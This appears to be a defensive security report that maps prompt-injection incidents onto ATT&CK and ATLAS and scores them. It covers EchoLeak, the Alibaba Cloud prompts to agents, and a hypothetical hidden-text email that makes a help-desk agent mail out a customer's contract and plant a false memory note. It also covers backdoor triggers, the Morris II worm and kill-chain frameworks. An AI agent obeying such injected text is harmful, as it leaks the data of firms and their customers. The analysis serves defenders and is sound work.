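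The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything in this attack, but somebody had to ask Copilot a question at step 3. The press called the attack "zero-click", and CyberInsider's *EchoLeak exploit enables silent data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as needing no user interaction, which is slightly too strong.

Accounts of the last step also differ. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the familiar form of the attack, in which the data leaves when someone clicks the link. If no one clicks, a program has to request the link's address by itself for the data to leave, as many programs do when they display an image.

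| Steps | ATT&CK version 20 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the email | Develop Capabilities (T1587), loosely | LLM Prompt Crafting; Retrieval Content Crafting |
| 2. Get it into the searchable mail | Phishing (T1566), loosely | RAG Poisoning |
| 3. Copilot retrieves it | **No entry** | RAG Poisoning, as its intended effect |
| 4. The model follows it | The new entry for prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
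| 5. Copilot selects sensitive data | Data from Information Repositories (T1213), loosely | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases |
| 6 and 7. The data leaves in a web address | The new entry for exfiltration through AI agents, the nearest match | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

ATLAS's Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation doesn't fit the last row. The data left because a program displayed Copilot's answer, so a firm that monitored only the agent's tools would have missed the leak.

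Before version 20, analysts had to map the whole attack to older ATT&CK entries. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* mapped it to Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) in version 18.1, with Initial Access, Collection and Exfiltration as its tactics. ATT&CK lists T1190 only under Initial Access, so the analyst added the other two. This was sensible, because Initial Access alone would have left out the theft.

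### One email and the employee's own permissions

The intruder in the CISA case typed a series of commands, each with its own goal. EchoLeak's attacker acts only once, by sending an email that puts the attacker's words into the prompt, steers the model, specifies what to steal and gets the stolen data sent out. An analyst who gives each of the attacker's actions its own row will therefore have a single row with four or five tactics in it.

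A table works better when each row is something the *system* does, as in the one above. Listing these steps also weakens the argument that an attack with little build-up leaves a defender few chances to stop it. The attacker needed little build-up, but Microsoft's software still had to search the mail, generate an answer and display it, and Microsoft could have intervened at any of those points.

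The table has no row for stolen credentials because the attacker didn't need any. Copilot could already read what the employee could read. Valid Accounts (T1078) doesn't apply because it covers attackers who obtain and use somebody's login. Changing the employee's password would not have stopped the attack.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes EchoLeak as circumventing Copilot's strict permission models. The permissions themselves appear to have held, since Copilot read data the employee was entitled to read, but it did so on a stranger's instructions. Aim Labs named this an "LLM Scope Violation", and TechRepublic quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

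This complicates detection because the search looks like the employee's own, so a defender would need to connect it to the email that triggered it.

Willison tests whether a system is open to this kind of theft by looking for what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Larkfield's agent has all three. None of them is a technique, so a team won't find the combination just by reading a catalogue of techniques and has to look for it in the system diagram.

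### Which tactic prompt injection belongs to

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes an injection as a possible "initial access vector", a way past the model's defences, and a means of issuing privileged commands. It adds that the effects can persist. An analyst could use this definition to justify mapping an injection to at least four tactics.

Initial Access fits EchoLeak, where an outsider with no account gets text into the prompt. It doesn't fit a Larkfield employee who types an injection into the staff chat window, because the employee already has access. Arguably, this tactic should also be reserved for the delivery of the text. ATLAS has a separate entry for delivery, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which covers hostile instructions in images and invoices as well as ordinary text. PromptRiskDB, an outside site that republishes ATLAS data, lists it under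 both Initial Access and Persistence.

In late 2025, ATLAS's matrix listed prompt injection under Execution, a tactic that MITRE's data file defines as resulting in "adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system". This can be literally true of a programming assistant. PromptRiskDB describes a case in which a planted prompt told Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to run a command that would send out configuration files containing credentials. Cursor asks the user before it runs such a command, which might have stopped the attack. But when an office assistant summarises an email, the attacker has no code to run, so the definition does not literally apply.

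Privilege Escalation better describes what an outsider gains. MITRE's examples of elevated access include an account with permission to perform a specific function, and Larkfield's agent has permission to search the drive. A June 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks closely resembles Larkfield's situation. According to PromptRiskDB, the researchers wrote malicious support tickets as outside users of Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. An AI agent with internal permissions then processed the tickets and could carry out the instructions in them.

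Prompt injection is an imperfect fit for privilege escalation, because the attacker never holds the agent's permissions and can use them only through the agent. It doesn't fit at all if the person injecting the text has the same rights as the agent. Jailbreaks are a worse fit, because a forbidden answer isn't a permission on any system, although ATLAS's matrix listed LLM Jailbreak under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion in late 2025.

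Persistence applies only when the text outlasts the session, as a sentence in Larkfield's memory store does. It doesn't apply to text that disappears when the ticket closes, even if the theft of the contract can't be undone.

No single tactic fits every case of prompt injection, and ATT&CK's conventions don't require one. The CISA mapping put Valid Accounts under two tactics because the intruder used it for two purposes. An analyst can likewise choose a tactic for each use of prompt injection based on what the attacker gains from it.

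When an agent with private data processes an outsider's text, Privilege Escalation is probably the most useful choice, because it highlights the difference between the sender's rights and the agent's. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that would remove this difference. Under this rule, when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. If a firm managed to apply the rule fully, an injected instruction could still produce a bad answer, but it would not give the sender any extra rights.

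ATLAS and ATT&CK each have an entry for prompt injection and another for removing data through an agent, so an analyst can record an injection even if no data was stolen. ATLAS also has separate entries for writing the injected text, hiding it, delivering it and storing it, while ATT&CK relies mostly on its general entries for those steps. ATLAS describes Initial Access as gaining access to an AI system, which fits a planted email more naturally than ATT&CK's wording about networks.

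### Phishing as a precedent

A defender of ATT&CK could object that none of this is very new. ATT&CK has long had an entry for Phishing, in which an attacker sends someone a message that persuades them to do something harmful, without needing to exploit a software flaw. Social Engineering (T1684) is broader. According to Positive Technologies, it covers manipulation through any communication channel and has Impersonation and Email Spoofing as sub-techniques. ATT&CK can presumably record text that manipulates a model too.

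Phishing can get a person to carry out the whole attack, as prompt injection does with an agent, although it usually gives the attacker something to use afterwards, such as a password. In a common fraud, a criminal impersonates a manager and asks a clerk to pay an invoice. The clerk makes the payment with their own valid permissions, much as Copilot used the employee's permissions to read files.

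Firms accept that some phishing messages will succeed, so they limit what one employee can do alone as well as filtering mail. The same approach suits an agent: limiting what it can do alone as well as filtering its inputs.

The comparison with phishing works less well after the message arrives. A clerk can tell a letter from a manager's instruction because the two arrive in different ways, and can become suspicious an hour later and call the security team. An attacker can test an email on a copy of a model until it works reliably, which they can't do with a particular clerk. A phishing victim also has to see the message, while text aimed at a model can be invisible to everyone who opens the email.

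### The NCSC's argument about SQL injection

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, says many security professionals he has spoken to assume that prompt injection is conceptually like SQL injection. He considers this dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix and prompt injection may never have one. Training a model to prioritise instructions and marking which parts of a prompt are data are both attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

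He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary program that lets an attacker misuse its rights, but he argues that with a model they can only make the attack less likely or less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

David C bases this argument on how models work, and concludes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. A future design might separate instructions from data more firmly, but the premise is hard to dispute for the systems firms run now.

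The argument is a strong objection to Servtep's use of T1190. That entry also covers SQL injection, and an analyst who files EchoLeak there will look for a patch. Microsoft did fix EchoLeak, but the fix covered one path through one product. By the standard that Strom and colleagues applied to SQL injection, prompt injection should have its own entry because defenders have to respond to it differently.

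It counts much less against the comparison with phishing, because nobody can patch a clerk either. The two arguments conflict only on the value of labelling the source. A banner reading "this email comes from outside the company" gives a clerk a reason for caution that doesn't depend on what the email says, but to a model the banner is more text in the same sequence. David C accepts that marking external content can make an injection harder, but a firm shouldn't rely on the label as a boundary.

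Phishing is therefore a good precedent for including prompt injection in ATT&CK, and a reasonable guide to recording how the injected text arrives. An analyst still needs the separate entry to record that the model followed the text.

### Cases from 2026

The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (August 2026) reported a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming assistant. An attacker could put crafted content in a workspace, which is a software project's folder. Once a user opened the workspace and sent Kiro a message, the content could make Kiro send out sensitive data.

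The user has to open the workspace and send a message, which is slightly more than in EchoLeak, but neither action looks risky. ATT&CK's User Execution (T1204) covers opening malicious files, and it fits opening the workspace. It fits sending the message less well, since the user may have typed something harmless. ATLAS's Triggered sub-technique describes that step better.

Another case, from December, is harder to map because the parties dispute whether it was an attack. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro had been using an AI agent to run queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that after about an hour, some calls began to return a block of English text addressed to the agent. The text contained a request for the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's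 code repository, the agent's name and model, its task and instructions, and the tools it was allowed to use. The developer noted that his queries required none of this information.

He thought something might have tampered with the tool or the connection, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A different client also received the text, but only when its request carried the official tool's exact identifying string.

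Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the responses were its own. It said that a high rate of calls from the user's agent had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. The company said it would use the details only for security, would in future act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would stop returning such measures as prompts.

The developer's tests came from one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request with the right identifier also produced the text. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had done so, so the incident is known only as an attempt.

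Text from an outside service told an agent to hand over information that its user hadn't asked it to share, which closely resembles an attack in form. An analyst could use LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect for the response and Discover AI Agent Configuration for the questions about tools and instructions. ATT&CK's Phishing for Information (T1598), which covers messages meant to extract details from a target, is also a close match.

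However, both catalogues attribute each technique to an "adversary", and Alibaba Cloud would presumably give that role to the user it suspected of abuse. Security teams do sometimes question suspicious visitors, for example by making them solve puzzles on websites, but this doesn't involve secretly asking a visitor's software for the user's login name.

A threat model takes the point of view of whoever has something to protect, so a threat modeller doesn't have to determine the company's motives. For a firm whose agents use the tool, the response is outside text that could expose the firm's information. It belongs in the firm's threat model whether the sender is a criminal or a supplier with an aggressive security policy. Alibaba Cloud's own threat model could properly list the firm's agent as a possible abuser.

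The valid certificate proved that the text came from Alibaba Cloud, but it didn't make the instructions safe to follow.

### A malicious email at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has limited its agent to the records of the customer whose email it is handling, but hasn't yet added a check on where the agent may send mail. An attacker wants the leasing contract of Harrow Dental, a fictional customer. They use a forged Harrow address to email the help desk a question about toner. In white text below the question, they instruct the agent to send Harrow's contract to a second address, and to save a note that copies of all Harrow's documents should go there too.

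| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS | What Larkfield could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker writes the email and hides the instructions | Develop Capabilities (T1587), loosely | LLM Prompt Crafting; LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Nothing until it arrives; then white text in the raw email |
| 2. They send it under Harrow's address | Social Engineering: Email Spoofing | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | The result of the mail server's checks on the sender |
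| 3. The model follows the hidden text | The new entry for prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | The sentence, in a log of the full prompt |
| 4. The agent opens Harrow's contract | Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039), in effect | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | A search for a contract on a ticket about toner |
| 5. The agent mails the contract out | The new entry for exfiltration through AI agents | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The request to the mail tool, with an unfamiliar recipient |
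| 6. The agent saves the false note | **No entry**; Email Forwarding Rule (T1114.003) is similar in effect | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | A new note, labelled with the email it came from |
| 7. Harrow sends a genuine email weeks later, and the note makes the agent copy its new contract to the attacker | The entry for exfiltration again | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002), then the exfiltration entry | The mail request, and the note in the prompt |

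The limit on records doesn't help, because the forged address makes the email count as Harrow's. ATT&CK is more useful than ATLAS at this step because its entry for spoofing covers an old problem with established defences, such as checking that a message came from the domain it claims. A team that used only ATLAS might focus on the hidden sentence and overlook how a stranger's email opened Harrow's file.

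At step 6, by contrast, only ATLAS has an entry that would lead the team to check the agent's memory. The note saved there does much the same job as the rule that an attacker with a stolen mailbox password often sets up to forward the victim's mail. But an administrator who checks the mail server for forwarding rules won't find one, because the instruction is an ordinary sentence in the note.

Step 4 shows why the team should log more than logins and file access. The agent is allowed to open a Harrow contract while working on a Harrow ticket, and may do so several times a day. This looks odd only when compared with the question about toner, so the record of the search has to include the ticket that led to it.

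Step 7 is likely to confuse investigators. The email that the agent was answering is genuine and contains nothing hostile, so they might suspect a fault in the model or a backdoor in its weights. The label on the note would lead them back to the forged email. Deleting that email wouldn't end the attack, which no longer depends on it. They also have to delete the note and anything the agent has since written based on it.

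## Joining techniques into attack chains, and the extensions proposed

Larkfield's team now has two tables of mapped steps, one for a tampered base model and one for a hostile email. The rows list the steps in their probable order but don't show which steps make others possible. In the email attack, the agent mails out Harrow Dental's contract at step 5 and saves a false note at step 6. The agent could save the note even if the outgoing mail were blocked, but a reader might conclude from the order that step 6 depends on step 5.

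The tables also leave out a step's preconditions, such as a mail tool that accepts any address. They don't show which steps are alternatives either. An attacker who can't get the model to obey a hidden sentence might still reach the same contract with a backdoor, but the two routes are in separate tables. An attack chain records the steps together with their preconditions and alternatives. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* of its format for drawing chains opens with security researcher John Lambert's 2015 remark that defenders think in lists and attackers think in graphs.

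### An attack flow for the help desk

The Center's format is called Attack Flow. Its diagrams consist mainly of actions, conditions, operators and assets. An action is one use of a technique. A condition is something that must be true before a later action can happen, such as the attacker having a password. Operators join separate paths, with AND used where the attacker needs all of them and OR where one is enough. An asset is something that an action changes or relies on.

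According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction*, an arrow between two actions means that the second can't happen until the first succeeds, which is a stronger claim than that the second came later. Analysts can also draw actions that appear in no catalogue, so they can include a step that Larkfield's team couldn't map. Version 4 of the drawing tool, announced in July, supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026, *Attack Flow*).

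The fragment below joins Larkfield's two attacks. The attacker wants Harrow's contract and writes from a forged Harrow address.

| Label | Kind | What happens, or what must be true | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Action | The attacker emails the help desk, with a hidden order to send out the contract | Nothing earlier |
| B | Condition | The application treats the email as Harrow's | A |
| C | Action | The wording alone makes the model obey (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect) | A |
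| D | Condition | The base model has a backdoor that survived Larkfield's fine-tuning | An earlier attack through the model hub |
| E | Action | The email includes the backdoor's secret phrase, which makes the model obey (no exact entry) | A and D |
| F | Action | The agent opens Harrow's contract (Data from AI Services: RAG Databases) | B, and either C or E |
| G | Condition | The mail tool accepts any recipient | Larkfield's own settings |
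| H | Action | The agent mails the contract out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) | F and G |
| I | Action | The agent saves a false note about Harrow (AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory) | B, and either C or E |

In a real attack flow, arrows and operators would replace the last column. The theft then reduces to one line of logic:

H requires B AND G AND (C OR E)

A filter that stopped every ordinary prompt injection would remove C but leave E. If Larkfield removes B or G, this theft fails no matter how the attacker controls the model. The Center calls such places choke points. The note at I doesn't depend on G, so fixing only the mail tool would leave the attacker's text in the agent's memory.

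Row D also includes the backdoor's survival through Larkfield's quarterly training. Neither catalogue could list this as an attacker's action, but an attack flow can include it as a condition.

A choke point is reliable only if the team has drawn all the paths. For example, a genuine Harrow employee might forward the attacker's text, and then B would hold without any forgery.

An attack tree follows much the same logic but starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Here the goal would be "Harrow's contract leaves Larkfield". Three conditions beneath it must all hold: the email counts as Harrow's, the mail tool accepts any address, and the model obeys. The last condition would split into the hidden wording and the backdoor. A tree is often easier to draw for an attack that hasn't happened, because the team can start with an item from its asset table. An attack flow is better for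 an incident, because it can include times, failed attempts and what the attacker tried next. A team needn't use separate tools, because the format's specification, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Language*, lists "attack-tree" among the kinds of flow an analyst can declare.

The team should also extend the diagram beyond the theft. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* recommends ending a flow with a technique from the Impact tactic, or with a condition stating that the impact is unknown. For Harrow's contract, the impact might be a false invoice that quotes the real terms of the lease.

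Two features of Attack Flow need care when the attack is hypothetical. Analysts can give each object a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the specification assigns 0 to any "what-if scenario", which would include nearly everything in Larkfield's fragment. The score measures whether a record is correct, not how likely an attack is. Version 4 also suggests ATT&CK techniques that tend to occur together, using what Cunningham and Robbins describe as a machine-learning model trained on threat reports and detection data. Few attacks on AI models have been recorded, so the suggestions will probably help more with the logins and file access around Larkfield's model than with steps C and E.

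### What a count of techniques misses

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts gives some evidence of how much a list of techniques can miss, although it covers attacks made with Anthropic's model, Claude, rather than attacks on models.

Technique counts barely separated skilled attackers from unskilled ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer report, also compares the counts with risk. The team summarised each account's activity and mapped it to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the person posed, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

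The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so in a simple linear model the number of techniques would account for roughly 7% of the variation in risk (0.27 squared). The espionage campaign that scored 100 used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign's operators had connected hacking tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran the tools itself and chose what to do with the results.

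Guru and colleagues argue that version 18 of ATT&CK has no identifiers for an AI system that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to turn next and acts without human intervention. They propose new categories that would cut across the existing tactics, and they were discussing changes with MITRE. In its summary of version 20, MITRE mentions AI-enabled techniques but not orchestration.

Anthropic's own risk score partly measures how much Claude contributed, so an attacker who let Claude run the operation would score highly almost by definition. Anthropic also chose accounts with enough detail to map, and it could see only what people did with Claude. The kind of technique did matter somewhat, as the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

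Orchestration may not belong in ATT&CK as a technique, because it is a way of linking techniques. Attack Flow can already represent part of it. An analyst can record when each action started and ended, which would show whether the attack ran at machine speed, and can diagram what the attacker did after a failure. The format has no field for whether a person or a model chose the next action, so the analyst has to put that in the description.

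### The promptware kill chain

Most of the proposed extensions for attacks on models concern prompts. The most developed is *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which argues that prompt injection has grown into a form of malware. It defines this malware, "promptware", as text, images or audio that exploit an application's model to carry out malicious activity. The paper divides an attack into seven stages and applies them to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The totals below are sums from its table of incidents.

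| Stage | What it means for promptware | Incidents, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The hostile input reaches the prompt | 36 |
| Privilege Escalation | The model bypasses its training or the application's instructions, as in a jailbreak | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt gets the model to reveal what data and tools are within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The input survives to affect later sessions | 17 |
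| Command and Control | The application keeps fetching fresh instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems | 11 |
| Actions on Objective | The attacker achieves the harm, such as theft or fraud | 36 |

Attackers may skip, combine or reorder stages. The strongest dependency between stages is that command and control needs persistence. It also needs an application that fetches text from the internet. In one of the two cases, from October 2024, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it check a web page for new commands. Reconnaissance comes after access here, whereas a conventional attacker usually studies a target first. The prompt can make the model gather information about its own environment, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know which application will read a poisoned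 web page.

Brodt and colleagues describe the incidents as prominent but state no rule for choosing them or for deciding whether a stage was present. Their count of attacks with four or more stages also varies, from at least 15 in the introduction to at least 21 in the abstract, and the incident table contains 22.

EchoLeak's stage count depends heavily on how its steps are classified. Brodt and colleagues give it four stages, counting Copilot's automatic mixing of outside and internal text as privilege escalation and the email's continued presence in the mailbox as persistence. Both choices are defensible, but the attacker would have sent only an email. Four other attacks among the 22 also reach a fourth stage only because the planted text stays in storage until the application retrieves it.

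In the same table, none of the three attacks from 2023 had four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. This supports Ee and colleagues' expectation that attacks on AI would become more elaborate. However, most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that go further than the last one. The trend is therefore better evidence of what agents now make possible than of what criminals do.

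ATLAS already has tactics that correspond to these stages, so the paper's main contribution is to describe how one stage enables another. It also distinguishes two kinds of persistence. A hostile manual on Larkfield's drive has an effect only when the system retrieves it to answer a question, while text in a general long-term memory enters every later conversation. In two of the cases, an injected prompt made an agent run code that installed conventional malware, and from then on an analyst could use ATT&CK as usual.

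The scheme does not cover weight tampering because Brodt and colleagues define promptware as input that manipulates a model while it is running. Larkfield could use the seven stages to describe the hostile email, but not the doctored download that precedes it. The evidence for the scheme is its fit to the 36 cases. The paper reports no trial in which other analysts applied the scheme, and names no organisation that uses it.

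### InjectLab, NVIDIA and Cisco

*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) groups 19 prompt attacks under six tactics. Howard argues that ATLAS lacked detail about attacks such as making a model adopt a false identity. ATLAS has since added more techniques, including 14 in October 2025 by Vectra AI's count, but these 14 concern agents more than the wording of prompts. InjectLab's most practical addition is a test file for each technique, containing a hostile prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. A small program copies the prompt so that the tester can paste it into a model.

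InjectLab is less useful for building attack chains. Some of its tactics, such as Prompt Injection and Role Override, are methods, so an analyst can't tell from the label what the attacker wants at that step. It deliberately excludes weight tampering. Howard drew the techniques from published research, reported flaws and jailbreaks shared online, and intends the framework for testers, detection engineers and teachers. The worked examples show how to run the tests but not how well models do on them.

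NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. In a loop called "iterate/pivot", the attacker uses one success to reach more data or rewrite an agent's goals. The framework supplements ATLAS with a short sequence that developers can remember and gives defences at each stage.

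NVIDIA's poison stage includes training data poisoning as one method, but mostly concerns planting text for the model to read. NVIDIA lists the conversation, long-term memory, shared documents and an agent's plans among the ways an attack can persist, but omits altered weights. The word "poison" could also confuse a team that reserves it for training data.

NVIDIA illustrates the stages with a hypothetical application that answers questions from a company's documents. An attacker hides instructions in a public forum post that the application indexes, and the attack later sends data out in a web address, as in EchoLeak. The application follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the example does not cover the loop, the most distinctive part of the framework. NVIDIA offers no incident data, but it says it applies many of the recommended defences through its own security products, so the approach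 has at least one user.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025) classifies threats instead of joining techniques into chains. It has separate lists for threats to the supply chain, threats to the Model Context Protocol (the standard for connecting models to tools) and harmful content. The list of harmful content is the clearest addition to ATLAS, because ATLAS covers what attackers do. The list lets a firm name what a model wrongly produced as well as the attack that caused it.

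Weight tampering fits most naturally in the supply-chain list. In an earlier taxonomy, Cisco defined supply-chain attacks to include compromising a model's integrity and breaking into the infrastructure used to develop models. That would cover both a doctored download and the contractor on Larkfield's build server. The earlier taxonomy also linked its entries to ATLAS identifiers, so a team can use the two together. The 2025 report has chapters on the taxonomy's structure, its use and its relation to regulation, but none on testing it against incidents. It presents standardisation as a "vision", which suggests that wide adoption was not yet close.

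A team that already uses ATLAS can take parts of these proposals without adopting any of them whole. Larkfield could use InjectLab's test files, the questions NVIDIA asks at each stage and the promptware paper's two kinds of persistence. It would still have to map for itself the route from a tampered model to a stolen contract.

### Lateral movement without a compromised machine

ATT&CK uses "lateral movement" only for controlling remote systems, but Brodt and colleagues also use the term for attacks in which only instructions move. One of their cases is Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024. A hostile email makes an AI email assistant copy the attacker's instructions into the messages it sends, and the recipients' assistants then follow those instructions too. The worm reaches new victims without stealing a password or breaking into any of their computers.

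The argument for keeping the term is that promptware, like a conventional intrusion, can reach many victims from one entry point. Conventional intruders exploit trust between systems, while promptware exploits shared documents, messages and the broad permissions that firms give their agents. The familiar name also helps a security team remember to check what else the first agent could reach, and ATLAS already uses it for a tactic.

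The objection is that the term then covers attacks that barely resemble each other. Brodt and colleagues attribute four of their 11 cases to the abuse of permissions. In one, a calendar invitation makes Google Assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. The attack crosses from one application to another, but it stays on the user's device and relies on a permission the assistant already had. An ATT&CK analyst would probably call this Execution. In another case, the programming agent Devin exposes a service to the internet, which is dangerous but doesn't give the attacker control of a second agent.

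Other sources define lateral movement differently. NVIDIA uses "pivot laterally" for poisoning more data sources to affect other users. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* places lateral movement and command-and-control in an agent's chain of tool calls, which reduces the whole attack to four steps. On that view, the theft of Harrow's contract might count as lateral movement because the agent uses its search tool and then its mail tool.

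A loose definition of "lateral movement" can also mislead responders, who will look for remote logins and connections between machines and may close the case after finding none. It makes figures impossible to compare as well. In Anthropic's figures, 54 of 832 accounts used Claude to move through networks in the ordinary sense, whereas the 11 of 36 promptware cases counted as lateral movement include instructions copied into emails.

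"Lateral movement" remains a useful term if it requires the attacker's instructions to gain control of another agent, account or machine whose permissions the first one lacked. Morris II meets this test, but the four permission cases probably don't, which leaves at most seven of the 11. The false note in Larkfield's memory also fails the test because it influences the same agent later, so it belongs under Persistence. A backdoored model that a hundred firms download doesn't involve lateral movement either, since each firm fetches its own copy.

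If Larkfield's agent instead sends Harrow a reply containing the attacker's instructions, and Harrow's AI assistant obeys them, this passes the test because the attacker now controls an assistant with access to another company's files. Larkfield should record it as "lateral movement, agent to agent, by email, no machine compromised", and draw Harrow's assistant as a separate asset. The evidence would be in the text of the reply, which a log of logins and network connections wouldn't contain.

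## Ranking the threats

Larkfield's team has mapped two attacks and can't deal with everything at once, so it has to decide which matters more. ATT&CK and ATLAS don't help much with this. ATLAS labels techniques by maturity, but neither catalogue estimates how likely an attacker is to try a technique on a firm that leases printers, or how much the firm would lose.

Three public systems help security teams rank threats to ordinary software. CVE gives each known vulnerability its own number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. CWE classifies the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CVSS scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. All three work best for a flaw in one product that its maker can fix.

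### How CVE and CWE handle EchoLeak

A CVE record names a vendor, a product and the affected versions so that customers can check whether they run one and install the update. EchoLeak only partly fits this design. Its record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has a dash instead of a version number and a tag for services that only the vendor hosts. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

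General susceptibility to prompt injection fits the CVE system much worse, because it has no single vendor and no unaffected version. A doctored model on a public hub could get a CVE number because it is a specific file, but someone would have to discover the backdoor first.

EchoLeak is classified under CWE-74, which covers programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in text they pass to another component. In SQL injection, a special element might be a quotation mark, but a prompt injection in ordinary language has no equivalent. CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, is specific to language models and describes the problem better, although "neutralization" still suggests that a cleaning step would make the text safe.

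EchoLeak's record doesn't use that entry. Its first version used CWE-77 (command injection), according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists CWE-77. An analyst searching for AI vulnerabilities by CWE number could therefore miss the best-known example.

### EchoLeak's severity score

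Version 3.1 of CVSS builds its base score from eight components. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, and so did the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GCVE gives both results:

| Component | Microsoft | NVD | What it means for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | The attacker can be anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | None | None | The attacker needs no account |
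| User interaction | None | None | Nobody else has to take part |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Whether the harm reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component |
| Confidentiality | High | High | The attacker can read sensitive data |
| Integrity | Low | None | Whether the attacker can alter anything |
| Availability | None | None | Copilot keeps working |
| **Base score** | **9.3 (Critical)** | **7.5 (High)** | |

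Each of the first four answers has a fixed weight, and multiplying them gives the exploitability sub-score:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Both sets of answers give an exploitability sub-score of 3.89, the highest possible. The NVD's answers give an impact sub-score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, where 0.56 is the weight for a High loss of confidentiality. The two sub-scores add up to 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft's answers give a larger impact sub-score, 4.72, partly because CVSS uses a different formula when the scope changes. CVSS then multiplies the sum of the two sub-scores by 1.08, which gives 9.3.

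The two scorers therefore agreed completely on how easy the attack was but differed on scope, presumably because Copilot and the files it reads can be treated as one system or two. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) describes another Copilot disclosure flaw that scored 7.5 with its scope unchanged, so how to score scope isn't settled even for one product.

"User interaction: None" is also debatable, since an employee had to ask Copilot a question for the attack to work. Changing that answer to "Required" would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. The newer CVSS 4.0 has an intermediate answer, "Passive", for people who take part without doing anything unusual, which would suit EchoLeak well.

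CISA assesses vulnerabilities separately. According to Genevois Informatique's log, it rated the technical impact of this one "partial" on 11 June 2025 and had changed the rating to "total" by 14 June. This case shows that competent people can read the same facts and disagree about whether a vulnerability is High or Critical, though one case can't establish how often scorers disagree.

None of these scores measures the likelihood of an attack. EPSS, a separate system, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. GCVE lists an EPSS probability of 7.2% for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, and Field Effect reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. The estimate may reflect the publicity EchoLeak received, and Larkfield shouldn't use it as a probability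 of attack.

### Why a tendency is harder to score than a flaw

Larkfield's two threats are harder to score than EchoLeak, which was a specific path through a specific product. One is a model that sometimes follows instructions from untrusted sources, and the other is a model that might have a backdoor.

Success is a matter of probability. CVSS allows only Low or High for attack complexity, with Low meaning that an attacker can expect the attack to work repeatedly. Suppose a hostile email succeeds one time in twenty. That sounds like High complexity, but an attacker can send fifty emails:

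chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

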